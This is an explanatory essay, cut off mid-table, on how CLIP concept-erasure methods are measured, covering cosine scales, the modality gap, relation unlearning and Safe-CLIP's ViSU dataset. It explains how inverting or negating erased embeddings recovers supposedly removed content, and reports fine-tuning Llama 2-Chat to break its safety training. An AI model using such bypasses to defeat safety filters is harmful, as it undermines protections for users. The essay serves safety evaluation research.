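# Testing the erasure of unsafe concepts with CLIP embeddings

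## What CLIP measures and what it means to erase a concept from it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a machine-learning model that places images and text in one vector space, so that a picture and a sentence that describes it end up close together. OpenAI released it in 2021. Models of this sort learn from pictures and captions gathered on the web, which include pornography, gore and abuse. Researchers have therefore tried to remove such material from CLIP, which they call concept erasure or unlearning. They often check the result by using CLIP's own measurements to see whether the caption of an unsafe picture still lies near that picture. Here, "unsafe" covers nudity, violence, and harmful relations between objects that are harmless in themselves. If the caption no longer lies near the picture, how much that proves about the model, or about an image generator that contains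 it, depends on what CLIP measures.

### Two encoders and one space

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers. A learned linear projection then maps each list into a common space, where the model rescales it to length one to produce the embedding. Because embeddings have length one, the dot product of any two equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and -1 if they point in opposite directions. CLIP uses this cosine similarity to measure how well an image and a text match. OpenAI trained several versions of CLIP, such as ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, which are named for the type and size of their image encoders and whose scores are not interchangeable.

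Training used 400 million image-text pairs. At each step the model received a batch of N pairs and had to pick out the N real pairings from the N × N possible ones. For the direction from images to texts, the quantity that training minimises is

$$\mathcal{L}_{I\to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of the i-th image, $y_j$ that of the j-th text, and $\tau$ a number called the temperature. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for image i. A mirror-image formula covers the direction from texts to images, and the full loss is the average of the two. The temperature is itself learned. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, give its final value in CLIP as 1/100, so in effect the model multiplies every cosine by 100 before comparing.

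A batch of three pairs shows what this does. The cosines below are invented, but of a realistic size.

| Image | "a dog on a beach" | "a dog in a park" | "a stone bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Dog in a park | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Stone bridge | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

In the top row the scaled values are 30, 28 and 15. The formula gives the right caption a probability of 0.88, the park caption 0.12 and the bridge caption practically nothing, so this row contributes -log 0.88, or 0.127. The park picture contributes 0.018 and the bridge next to nothing, which makes an average of 0.048. Reading down the columns gives 0.032 for the other direction, and the whole loss is 0.040. Nearly all of it comes from confusing the two dogs. (OpenAI's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each picture had plenty of near neighbours to confuse it with.)

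Subtracting 0.1 from every number in the table would not change the loss, which depends only on the differences within a row or column. Training therefore does not push a matching pair towards a cosine of 1, as long as the mismatched pairs stay lower. But small differences matter a lot. At this temperature, a cosine 0.05 higher makes the right caption about 150 times as probable as a wrong one.

### The scale of the scores

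This is why CLIP's cosines occupy only a small part of the range from -1 to 1. *CLIPScore* (2021), which turned the cosine into a metric for image captions, reports no negative value between a caption and its image in any of four collections. Its footnote, quoted in *Faster Diffusion* (2023), gives the usual range as roughly zero to roughly 0.4. For well-matched pairs, *Modest-Align* (2025) found a mean score of 30.48 on COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and scores around 30 in three other collections. These scores are cosines multiplied by 100, so the cosine between a photograph and a good description of it is about 0.30, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees.

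Published scores are easy to misread because they use different scales. *CLIPScore* multiplies the cosine by 2.5 to spread it over the range from 0 to 1, but its appendix justifies this factor only for ViT-B/32. *Faster Diffusion* notes that some papers apply the factor and report about 0.75 for generated images, while others omit it and report about 0.3 for the same quality of match.

The typical cosine for unrelated pairs is harder to establish. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) compared COCO images and captions across all pairings and found an average near zero. This seems inconsistent with *CLIPScore*, which observed no negative values, but *CLIPScore* used captions meant for their images rather than random pairings, and the model versions may differ. Liang and colleagues report figures that allow a second estimate: an average cosine of 0.47 between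 CLIP's image embeddings, 0.51 between its text embeddings, and a distance of 0.82 between the centres of the two groups. If all three describe the same vectors, the average image-text cosine is about 0.15. The average for unrelated pairs is therefore between 0 and 0.15, depending on the model, and the range from "unrelated" to "good match" may be as little as 0.15 wide.

Captions that are only slightly wrong can score as high as correct captions do in other datasets. *FINEMATCH* (2024), a dataset of captions with deliberately wrong details, has average CLIP scores between 0.30 and 0.35.

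| Pair | Typical cosine | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph and its own caption | about 0.30 | *Modest-Align*, COCO |
| Photograph and a caption with a wrong detail | 0.30 to 0.35 | *FINEMATCH* |
| Photograph and an arbitrary caption | about 0 | *SpLiCE*, COCO |
| Photograph and an arbitrary caption | about 0.15 | estimate from Liang and colleagues |
| Two arbitrary images, or two arbitrary texts | 0.3 to 0.5 | *SpLiCE*; Liang and colleagues |

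*CLIPping the Limits* (2024), a study of searching through driving images, argues against using any fixed cosine threshold, such as 0.2, to separate matches from non-matches. The range of cosines depends on the wording of the query, and common things like "road" and "sky" have their own ranges whether or not the images show them. A score of 0.18 for a caption about violence therefore means little without knowing what the same caption scores with ordinary pictures.

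### The modality gap

In the last row of the table, two arbitrary sentences are at least as close to each other as a photograph is to its own caption. Liang and colleagues traced this to CLIP placing images in one region of the space and texts in another, which they named the modality gap. They measured the gap as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, and got 0.82 on 5,000 COCO pairs. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2024) describes the two regions as separate ellipsoid shells, neither centred on the origin.

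Part of the gap exists before training. A network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two networks with different random weights have different cones. The rest comes from the loss. When Liang and colleagues shifted the two groups of embeddings towards each other, the loss went up. At CLIP's temperature, it was lowest at a distance of 0.82. They also trained two small models from scratch on COCO. The gap in one grew from 1.19 to 1.30, and the gap in the other, which they had adjusted to start near zero, grew to 0.75. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to contrastive training alone, since a gap remained in a simulation without the other suspected causes. The causes are still disputed (*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists half a dozen candidates), but the gap itself is well established. *Cross-Modal Redundancy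 and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports gaps of 0.72 to 1.05 in six models on COCO.

The modality gap does no harm in most uses. Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* that a search succeeds when the right item scores higher than every other item, however high or low the scores are. Dhimoïla and colleagues closed the gap by removing the features that respond only to images or only to texts, and this did not hurt performance. A good part of an image-text cosine therefore has nothing to do with what the picture shows.

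Image-text scores and text-text scores are on different scales and should not be compared with each other. Fine-tuning, which is how researchers usually alter CLIP, can also change the scale itself. In *Cross the Gap* (2025), fine-tuning a ViT-B/32 at a temperature of 1 reduced the modality gap to 0.007, while fine-tuning at 0.01 left it at 0.88, even though neither run involved erasing a concept. If the scores of unsafe pairs fall after an erasure run, the fall is therefore informative only when compared with the scores that harmless pairs get from the same altered model.

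### Suppression and removal

*CLIPErase* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the task for a model trained on a dataset $D$. The forget set $D_f$ holds the examples whose influence should be removed, and the retain set $D_r = D - D_f$ holds the rest, on which the model should behave as before. The method fine-tunes both encoders to lower the cosine similarity of image-text pairs in the forget set, while repeating the original training on the retain set. Other methods use redirection, training the encoder to give an unsafe input the embedding of a safe counterpart. One of these is *Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023), which appears throughout the later tests.

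In practice, the forget set rarely comes from CLIP's own training data. Yang and colleagues used public datasets instead. They took either whole classes from CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images, or all the image-caption pairs in Flickr30K that contain a chosen concept, which make up about 1% of that dataset. Such a set is a sample of the concept, and researchers hope that a model trained to forget the sample will also forget other examples of the concept.

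The stated aim is to remove the influence of the forget set, whereas the working criterion is that its images and captions "should no longer be aligned". When the altered model classified none of the forgotten CIFAR-100 images correctly, Yang and colleagues took the 0% as confirming "complete unlearning". But the same score could result from suppression, where the concept no longer shows up under the test's inputs though the model may still contain it, or from removal, where the information is gone and no input or probe can recover it.

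CLIP can stop matching captions to images of a concept even though both encoders retain the information about it. Suppose someone leaves the image encoder unchanged but alters the text encoder so that it applies a fixed rotation to the usual vector of every caption mentioning nudity, moving it to a region with no image vectors. The cosine similarity between those captions and their matching images collapses. Yet reversing the rotation restores the original vectors exactly, and a simple classifier could now identify those captions more easily than before, because they are grouped apart from the rest.

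Something similar happens in unaltered CLIP. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) compared images with their captions and with scrambled versions in which the descriptions had been swapped. The cosine hardly distinguished the two. After a linear map was applied to the text embeddings, the correct captions scored notably higher, so the embeddings already contained information about which description belonged to what, but the image-text cosine did not reflect it. This matters most when content is unsafe because of how its parts relate. "A man hits a dog with a stick" and "a dog brings a man a stick" share most of their parts, and a test based on cosines may barely detect the difference, both before and after erasure.

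Removal, strictly understood, is a claim about every possible input and every possible probe. Tests can refute it and cannot establish it.

### The model nobody has

A more workable standard, in principle, is to compare the altered model with the same model retrained from scratch on the retain set alone. None of the retrained model's abilities depend on the forget set, because it never trained on that data. The erasure is fully successful if no test can distinguish the two models.

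The retrained model need not score zero on anything. It would have learned about skin, beds and bodies from harmless pictures, and might place a nude photograph near a sensible caption. Even random guessing among the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 is right 1% of the time. Very low scores on the forget set may therefore be lower than the retrained model's, and a model that avoids a concept with unusual consistency can presumably still recognise it.

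Outsiders cannot build this reference for CLIP. OpenAI never released the 400 million training pairs, as *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) notes, so no one else can remove the unsafe ones and retrain. Retraining would also take a lot of compute. Radford and colleagues trained their largest Vision Transformer for 12 days on 256 V100 graphics processors, and their largest convolutional model for 18 days on 592 of them. Open replicas exist, but they are not independent of the original model. Much of the OpenCLIP family was trained on LAION-2B, whose image-text pairs were selected with OpenAI's CLIP, as *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out. Retraining small models is feasible, and Liang and colleagues trained several for their study of the gap, but these can serve as a reference only for other small models.

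The nearest substitute for a full-sized reference is a CLIP-type model trained on DataComp-1B, a web collection that its makers had filtered for NSFW ("not safe for work") content. Poppi and colleagues gave this model unsafe captions and let it choose from a mixture of ordinary images and unsafe ones from three sources. It still picked an unsafe image in 55.6%, 49.7% and 64.0% of cases, depending on the source, compared with 57.1%, 55.2% and 47.8% for OpenAI's CLIP. Poppi and colleagues conclude that cleaning data at this scale does not work in practice, and they fine-tune instead. The figures would also fit if the filter worked well enough and the model pieced the concepts together from the remaining data. The two models differ in much besides the filter, so the comparison cannot show which explanation is right. Without a proper reference, most tests compare the altered CLIP with the original,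 which measures how much the model has changed but not how much it should have changed.

### Why test on CLIP, and which CLIP

CLIP is still worth using, partly because the experiments need little compute. Yang and colleagues ran their erasure on a single V100. Scoring takes even less, because each image and text is encoded only once and every comparison after that is a dot product. CLIP also has direct applications that erasure could make safer. Image search engines can rank results by its cosines, and moderation filters can compare uploads with written descriptions of forbidden content. These applications use the embeddings directly, so a test on embeddings measures what they rely on.

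The third reason is that other systems use CLIP's encoders. The image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4 processes prompts with the text encoder of ViT-L/14, though it uses the output in a somewhat different form from the single vector described above. LLaVA, a language model that can describe pictures, processes them with CLIP's image encoder. Altering an encoder might make the larger system safer with little work.

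Readers can easily lose track of which CLIP a result is about, because even a single paper may use more than one. *Safe-CLIP* fine-tunes a CLIP model to erase unsafe concepts, then places the altered encoders inside Stable Diffusion and LLaVA. To build the training data, it uses the original CLIP to rank machine-written unsafe sentences by their similarity to the safe originals. Other researchers use CLIP to judge a generator's finished pictures by the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the picture and the prompt.

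When CLIP is the model under erasure, a drop in cosine similarity is evidence about its two encoders. When CLIP is a component of a generator, the same drop does not show what the generator will draw, because the rest of the generator was itself trained on images and remains unchanged. When CLIP is used to evaluate the generated pictures, its scores are limited by their narrow range and by CLIP's poor encoding of relations between objects. An altered CLIP is particularly unreliable for this purpose, because an unsafe picture may score low either because the generator failed to follow the prompt or because the altered CLIP no longer detects what the picture shows.

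## Similarity scores before and after erasure

The simplest test of an erasure needs only CLIP. A researcher computes the cosine similarity of caption-image pairs showing the target concept, before and after altering the model. The erasure counts as a success if these similarities fall while those of harmless pairs stay about the same.

Anilkumar, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship-Aware Safety Unlearning for Multimodal LLMs*, base their case on this comparison and apply it to a difficult kind of content. A picture of a child or of wine is harmless, but a picture of a child drinking wine is not. Erasing "child" or "wine" from the model would damage many innocent uses, so they try to erase only the relation. Their problem statement also requires that erasure preserve two safe cases, an adult drinking wine and a child next to a wine bottle who isn't drinking.

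### Turning a relation into a training target

The method starts from a graph whose nodes are objects and whose edges are relations. The target is one edge, written O1–R1–O2. Around it, the researchers draw the edges they want to keep: R1 between O1 and a new object O3, R1 between O2 and a new object O4, and another relation R2 between O1 and O2. In the experiment, the target was a kid eating a hamburger. The last three examples in this table are illustrations, since the study does not list its own.

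| Edge | Example | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| O1–R1–O2 | a kid eating a hamburger | erase |
| O1–R1–O3 | a kid eating an apple | keep |
| O4–R1–O2 | an adult eating a hamburger | keep |
| O1–R2–O2 | a kid holding a hamburger | keep |

Each part of the graph supplies image-text pairs, and these feed a loss with six terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_3 + \lambda_{adv}\mathcal{L}_{adv} + \beta\mathcal{L}_1 + \alpha\mathcal{L}_2 + \delta\mathcal{L}_4 + \gamma\mathcal{L}_c$$

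The term $\mathcal{L}_3$ erases the target concept by lowering the cosine between the target captions and the target images. $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ does the same for reworded versions of the captions, so that a user cannot get around the erasure with a synonym. Three terms keep cosines high: $\mathcal{L}_1$ for the safe edges, $\mathcal{L}_2$ for the single objects, and $\mathcal{L}_4$ for random concepts unrelated to the target. $\mathcal{L}_c$ keeps the altered model close to the original. The Greek letters are weights. Anilkumar and colleagues write that they had to tune these precisely to avoid damaging the model, but they give no values.

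Training leaves CLIP's own weights unchanged and adjusts only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. The researchers see another benefit, which is that the change can be isolated and possibly reversed. For erasure, this is also a weakness, because anyone who can detach the adapter recovers the original CLIP, including what it learned about hamburgers. A developer could merge the adapter into the weights before releasing the model. Whether the erasure holds would then depend on what the merged model still contains.

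Two of Google's Gemini models generated the training data, one producing the images and the other the captions. The researchers reviewed the output themselves. They argue that this method can produce a training set for any relation, even one with no existing dataset. That seems optimistic for the relations that matter most, since a commercial image generator presumably won't draw many of them.

The researchers used a harmless stand-in, a kid eating a hamburger, to be sure that any loss of the relation came from their method and not from CLIP's original training. CLIP's training data may include few pictures of a truly unsafe scene, in which case a low score after erasure would prove little. The data surely includes kids eating hamburgers, and the starting score of about 0.30 for a reworded caption is typical of a good match in CLIP. The stand-in therefore suits a test of the mechanism, but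 the test doesn't show whether a relation that appears rarely, or mostly in euphemisms, would respond in the same way.

### The measured change

The researchers tested the erasure on three variations of the target, which they call attacks.

| Variation | Example | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Youngster taking a bite of a meat patty" | 0.301 | -0.387 | -0.688 |
| Context | the scene set in a futuristic city street at night | 0.252 | -0.236 | -0.488 |
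| Out-of-distribution image | a picture in the style of Van Gogh | 0.272 | -0.430 | -0.701 |

They also scored pairs that the erasure was supposed to leave alone. Their examples include a happy child, a delicious hamburger, people drinking coffee and the Eiffel Tower.

| Preserved case | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single node | 0.282 | 0.343 | +0.061 |
| New safe edge | 0.216 | 0.261 | +0.045 |
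| New safe node | 0.287 | 0.298 | +0.012 |
| New neutral edge | 0.322 | 0.275 | -0.047 |

The study reports these changes as absolute values, from 0.012 to 0.061, which don't show that three of the four scores went up. Increases are expected with a loss that rewards higher cosines for safe pairs.

Leaving terms out made the method do worse. Training on $\mathcal{L}_3$ alone erased the target but caused the largest drift elsewhere, and leaving out $\mathcal{L}_c$ increased the drift of the single objects. The adversarial term helped the erasure carry over to paraphrases.

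Scores for the target concepts fell by 0.49 to 0.70, while scores for the preserved concepts changed by at most 0.06, so a general change in the scale of the cosines cannot explain the result. In the altered model, captions about a kid eating a hamburger no longer match pictures of that scene. It is harder to say what else can be concluded from these scores.

### What the training itself guarantees

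The results table reports the same quantity that the training minimised. Given enough trainable weights and steps, gradient descent will lower almost any average cosine similarity, whether or not the underlying information is removed. The scores show that the training reached its objective and that the effect carries over to some variations. They are weak evidence of forgetting in any other sense, because no independent measurement accompanies them.

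Paraphrases are not a very independent test either, since $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ trains against reworded captions. The study does not state whether the test paraphrases differ from the training ones.

The Van Gogh result looks stronger because no term in the loss deals with artistic style, but a model could produce it without having learned anything general about the scene. CLIP's image embeddings all point partly in the same direction, and Liang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.47 between them. The average image vector therefore has a length of about √0.47, or 0.69. A caption's average cosine with all pictures equals its dot product with that average vector, so a caption pointing directly away from it would score -0.69 on average with pictures of every kind, in any style. A model that has simply moved the target captions away from pictures in general could easily reach scores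 of -0.24 to -0.43.

Scoring the target captions against unrelated pictures would show whether the erasure acted on the caption alone. If "a kid eating a hamburger" also scores -0.4 with a picture of a bridge, then it did. Anilkumar and colleagues report no such scores.

They also give no sizes for their test sets and no measure of spread, so a reader cannot tell whether the -0.387 is an average over five pairs or five hundred. They don't name the version of CLIP either, which matters for reading the "before" column because a larger version may have a different distribution of cosines, as *CLIPScore* warned. All the results concern a single relation, so they show that the method can work but don't provide an estimate of how often it would.

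The experiment covers only CLIP, despite the "multimodal LLMs" in the paper's title. The researchers plan to adapt the loss to the image-generating part of diffusion models, which would have to produce a safe picture from the same prompt. They have yet to measure the effect on zero-shot classification and on retrieval in both directions. They also want to replace simple paraphrases with prompts from a model trained to find the hardest cases, including misspellings. They propose a benchmark that would go beyond cosine similarity and check whether a model trained to unlearn a child drinking wine can still produce a child holding a wine glass. Their review of earlier work notes a common conclusion that many unlearning methods suppress concepts more than they remove them. Their two tables don't show whether this is also true of their own method.

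### Scores below those of unrelated pairs

All three target scores ended below zero, whereas unaltered CLIP gives unrelated pairs an average score of 0 to 0.15. The pair with a cosine of -0.39 is therefore as easy to distinguish from unrelated pairs as it was before erasure, but now because its score is unusually low instead of unusually high.

Suppose a gallery holds 10,000 pictures, 20 of which show a kid eating a hamburger. After the erasure, the caption "a kid eating a hamburger" scores about -0.39 with those 20 and, we assume, about 0.1 with the rest. A search engine that lists the best matches first will put the 20 at the end, where users are unlikely to see them. But anyone who lists the worst matches first will get all 20 at the top. Multiplying the caption's embedding by -1 has the same effect, since it reverses the sign of every cosine. The paraphrased caption would then score 0.387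 with its pictures, higher than the 0.301 it scored before the erasure.

This trick requires access to the embeddings, which anyone who downloads the model has but the ordinary user of a search engine does not. It also depends on the unrelated pictures having stayed near 0.1. If the target captions have instead moved away from all pictures alike, reversing the order may not bring the right pictures to the top. In that case, a single threshold would pick out the captions that the developer wanted to erase, because no normal sentence scores -0.4 with every picture. Either way, the scores differ from those of a model that never learned the concept.

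Unlearning researchers call this problem the Streisand effect, after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made it famous. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) warns that when an unlearned model differs greatly from a retrained one, its odd behaviour can reveal what the developer removed. *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (2024) checks for the effect by comparing a classifier's predictions on forgotten images with its predictions on test images, and aims for nearly identical distributions. By the same principle, target pairs in CLIP should score like ordinary mismatches after erasure.

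The negative scores follow from the loss. An average cosine has its minimum at -1, and lowering it from 0.1 to 0.0 reduces the loss exactly as much as lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2. $\mathcal{L}_3$ has no stopping point for when the pair has become unrelated, so only the other terms or the end of training can keep the score from falling further. The forgetting loss of Yang and colleagues has the same form, and they say it drives the dot product "towards zero or negative values", as though the two were equally good. *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust* (2025) identifies a related danger, that fine-tuning can corrupt the structure CLIP has learned in its embedding space when the direction of forgetting is ambiguous.

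The proper target is the score of unrelated pairs. One could measure this score, b, by pairing the target captions with arbitrary pictures in the original model, and then minimise

$$(\cos(x, y) - b)^2$$

where x and y are the embeddings of a target image and its caption. This loss reaches its minimum at b and resists any further fall. A single number would still not guarantee that the pairs are indistinguishable from unrelated ones, but at least it would not reward the inversion.

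For a relation, even b is probably too low a target. A model trained on many pictures of kids, hamburgers and people eating, but none of a kid eating a hamburger, would still recognise most of what such a picture shows and give its caption a decent score. A better target would be the caption's score with a picture of a kid sitting beside an untouched hamburger. In the graph above, that picture belongs to an edge that the erasure should keep.

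### How small a shift matters

Lowering a cosine far below competing cosines also has less effect than the size of the drop suggests, because CLIP multiplies its cosines by 100, a factor known as the logit scale. Radford and colleagues set 100 as the upper limit for this scale. According to *MuMIC* (2022), training starts from a temperature of 0.07, equivalent to a scale of about 14, and the cap keeps training stable.

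Take a picture of a kid eating a hamburger and two candidate captions, the target caption and a rival with a cosine of 0.25. The probability of the target caption is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-100\,(s - 0.25)}}$$

where s is its own cosine.

| Cosine of the target caption | Lead over the rival | Probability of the target caption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 99.3% |
| 0.27 | 0.02 | 88% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 50% |
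| 0.24 | -0.01 | 27% |
| 0.20 | -0.05 | 0.7% |
| 0.10 | -0.15 | about 1 in 3 million |
| -0.39 | -0.64 | about 1 in 6 × 10²⁷ |

A fall from 0.30 to 0.24 turns near certainty into a probable loss, and by 0.20 the matter is settled. The whole drop for paraphrases in the hamburger study was 0.69, of which the first 0.06 would have been enough to flip this decision. Everything below 0.10 changes a probability that was already negligible. (At the initial scale of 14, a cosine of 0.30 would have beaten 0.25 with a probability of only 67%, so the sensitivity comes from training and not from the cosines themselves.)

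One therefore cannot rank erasure methods by how much they lower target scores. Lowering the scores by 0.08 may change every decision that a search engine or filter makes, so lowering them by 0.7 may have no further effect on those decisions.

A margin still has some value, because rewording a caption or changing the setting of a scene changes its score. An erasure that leaves the target's score only just below its rivals' scores could fail on the next variation. In the hamburger study, the scores for paraphrases and for new contexts ended 0.15 apart, and a margin of 0.01 would be useless against variation of that size. Lowering the target's score from about 0.30 to about 0.10, the level of unrelated pairs, would already put it 0.15 below a rival at 0.25, without any inversion.

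The same arithmetic makes the preserved cases look less secure, although Anilkumar and colleagues call their drift minimal. At a scale of 100, the fall of 0.047 for the neutral edge divides the odds of the right caption by about 110 if the scores of rival captions don't change. A caption that had led by 0.03 would then trail by 0.017. If the rival scores fell equally, the odds would stay the same. They report each preserved caption's score with its own picture but no scores for rivals, so the drift could be harmless or could alter many decisions. The increases are equally hard to interpret, since a caption whose score rises by 0.06 may begin to score highest on pictures that belong to other captions.

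### Relations and word order

It is doubtful that CLIP's cosine between "a kid eating a hamburger" and its picture reflects the eating, although the argument so far has assumed that it does. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) to measure how well CLIP and similar models capture sentence structure. Its relation test gives the model a picture and two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", and counts how often the right caption gets the higher score. The test has 23,937 cases covering 48 relations.

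Guessing would be right half the time. CLIP ViT-B/32 averaged 61% on verbs and 56% on spatial relations. It scored 57% on "eating". Figures for individual verbs are rough because they often have only ten or twenty cases, but "wearing" has 949, and CLIP scored 47% on those. A second test, with 28,748 cases, swaps properties between objects ("the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door"), and CLIP scored 62%.

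A bag-of-words model treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words, and CLIP comes close to being one. Given a COCO picture, it ranked a correct caption first in 50% of cases, and still did so in 34% after Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in every caption. On Flickr30K the figure fell from 78% to 59%. The researchers stress how much performance survives, and the loss is small for several of the models they tested. CLIP lost about a third of its correct answers on COCO, so it does use word order to some extent, but it kept most of its accuracy without it.

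The training task explains this. To pick the right caption from a batch, CLIP has to detect that a picture contains a horse and grass. It hardly ever has to detect which of them is eating, because the batch is unlikely to contain another caption with the same words in different roles. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues added such captions and the most similar pictures to each batch while fine-tuning CLIP, accuracy on relations rose from 63% to 81% (a different average from the one used above), and accuracy on "eating" rose from 57% to 100%.

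In the study of scrambled captions described in the first section, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh traced such failures to the comparison of image with text, not to the encoders. They tested CLIP on generated scenes with two coloured shapes, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. CLIP chose the right caption over one with the colours swapped 56% of the time. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses only the finished embedding, to name the colour of a given shape. On combinations it had not seen in training, the probe was correct 96% of the time for images and 100% for texts, compared with 12% for guessing among the eight colours.

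A control experiment makes the image result more convincing than the text result. The researchers trained new encoders to recognise every colour in a scene while ignoring which shape it belonged to. Probes on these encoders scored 66% for images but 85% for texts, so a high score is weaker evidence of binding for texts. In another experiment, a linear classifier used only image embeddings to detect whether a single red sphere was present among green spheres and red cubes. It was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the scene, while cosine similarity with matching captions stayed at chance.

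On the ARO relation test, the study's linear map, a single matrix applied to the text embeddings, raised accuracy from 63% to 82%, about as much as fine-tuning the whole model had done. This only worked when the matrix was trained on data that included captions with swapped words. Without them, accuracy was 59%. The study concentrates on properties and objects, so its account of relations such as "hitting" or "drinking" relies mainly on that one benchmark result. Still, a single matrix probably could not have recovered the relations if the encoders had discarded them.

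Suppose a developer wants CLIP to forget pictures in which person A attacks person B, but keep those in which B attacks A. If unaltered CLIP picks the correct one of the two captions only 60% of the time, a fall to 50% after erasure is a small change that could easily be lost in noise. Even if the fall were detected, both encoders might still hold the distinction.

Harms that depend on a particular word are easier for CLIP to detect. "A child drinking wine" and "an adult drinking wine" differ in what the picture contains, as well as in who does what. On SugarCrepe, another benchmark, unaltered CLIP preferred the right caption 80% of the time when the wrong one replaced a part, and 62% of the time when it swapped parts. The hamburger experiment is of the easier kind, so CLIP should be able to detect the differences that matter for it.

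The study does not report those contrasts. It gives no separate score for an adult eating a hamburger or for a kid holding one, although its graph requires both edges and its problem statement requires the equivalents for wine. A happy child and a delicious hamburger each kept their scores, which shows that the single objects survived, but not that the model can still match a caption to a picture containing both. An erasure that responded to any scene with a kid and a hamburger would produce the same two tables.

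Four similarity scores would be enough to determine what the method has erased. If only the score for a kid eating a hamburger falls, the method has erased the relation as intended. If the score for an adult eating a hamburger also falls, it has erased the eating of hamburgers. If the score for a kid holding a hamburger also falls, it has erased the combination of kid and hamburger, regardless of the relation between them. In that case, the score for a family photograph with a child at one end of the table and a bottle of wine at the other would fall too. The score for a kid eating an apple would show whether the damage had spread to children's meals in general.

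## Retrieval tests with safe and unsafe items

A similarity score means little on its own, so retrieval tests compare it with the scores of other items. The researcher takes a query, such as an unsafe caption, and a gallery of images. The model computes the cosine similarity between the query and each image, then ranks the images by it. The researcher checks whether the image designated as correct is near the top. Recall at k (R@k) is the share of queries whose correct item is among the first k. The test also works in the other direction, with an image as the query and a gallery of captions.

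Retrieval tests depend only on the order of the scores, so a uniform shift in the scores does not change the results, and the modality gap has little effect. But R@10 treats an item at rank 11 the same as an item in last place, so it would not detect the inverted scores of the hamburger experiment.

To test an erasure, the researcher mixes safe and unsafe items in the gallery and decides which one counts as correct for each query. For an unsafe caption, successful erasure lowers recall if the correct image is the unsafe one it describes, while successful redirection raises recall if the correct image is a safe one of a similar scene. The researcher can compute both scores from the same sorted list.

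### The ViSU dataset

Scoring redirection requires a dataset that pairs every unsafe caption with a specific safe image. None existed, so Poppi and colleagues built ViSU (Visual Safe-Unsafe) for *Safe-CLIP*. It contains 165,000 quadruplets, each with a safe image, its caption, an unsafe version of the caption and an unsafe image. The safe images and captions come from COCO, and the unsafe ones are synthetic. The tests use 5,000 quadruplets.

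Llama 2-Chat, a language model, wrote the unsafe captions. Poppi and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100 hand-checked pairs of safe and unsafe sentences, which was enough to break its safety training. They then trained it to produce sentences that GPT-3.5 classified as unsafe and that stayed close to the original caption. For each caption, they prompted the model to add content from one of 20 categories, chosen at random. The categories include violence, nudity, suicide, theft, drug use and obscene gestures. A public image generator trained on NSFW material made a picture from each unsafe sentence.

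Twenty people checked 1,000 of the quadruplets. They judged 89.6% of the "unsafe" sentences to be unsafe, but only 73.2% of the "unsafe" images. A retrieval test on ViSU therefore counts as unsafe many images that a viewer would find harmless. The raters also found the safe and unsafe sentences coherent with each other in 82.8% of cases.

The safe and unsafe halves of a pair can be very loosely related. In one published example, a pizza beside a jar of olives and a glass of wine became a severed hand on an altar beside a jar of organs and a glass of holy water. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) criticises ViSU for such weak pairings, which add noise to the evaluation. The unsafe images, however, closely match their captions because the generator worked from those captions. The average cosine similarity between an unsafe image and its caption is 0.298, about the same as for a photograph and its caption.

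An unsafe caption has one image in the gallery that was made to match it and a designated safe image that may show something else. A model could rank the matching image higher for reasons unrelated to harm, such as the presence of an altar.

### How Safe-CLIP redirects unsafe inputs

Safe-CLIP's text encoder should ignore whatever is unsafe in a sentence and encode the rest as the original CLIP would. Write $\mathcal{T}$ and $\mathcal{V}$ for the text and image encoders during fine-tuning, $\mathcal{T}_0$ and $\mathcal{V}_0$ for frozen copies of the originals, $t$ and $v$ for a safe caption and image, and $t^\star$ and $v^\star$ for their unsafe versions. For captions, the aim is

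$$\mathcal{T}(t^\star) \approx \mathcal{T}(t) \approx \mathcal{T}_0(t)$$

and the same holds for images, with $\mathcal{V}$ and $v$. Four losses work towards this, two for redirection and two for preserving the embeddings of safe inputs.

| Loss | Input to the altered encoder | Target from the frozen copy | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirection, across modalities | unsafe caption; unsafe image | safe image; safe caption | contrastive |
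| Redirection, within a modality | unsafe caption; unsafe image | safe caption; safe image | cosine |
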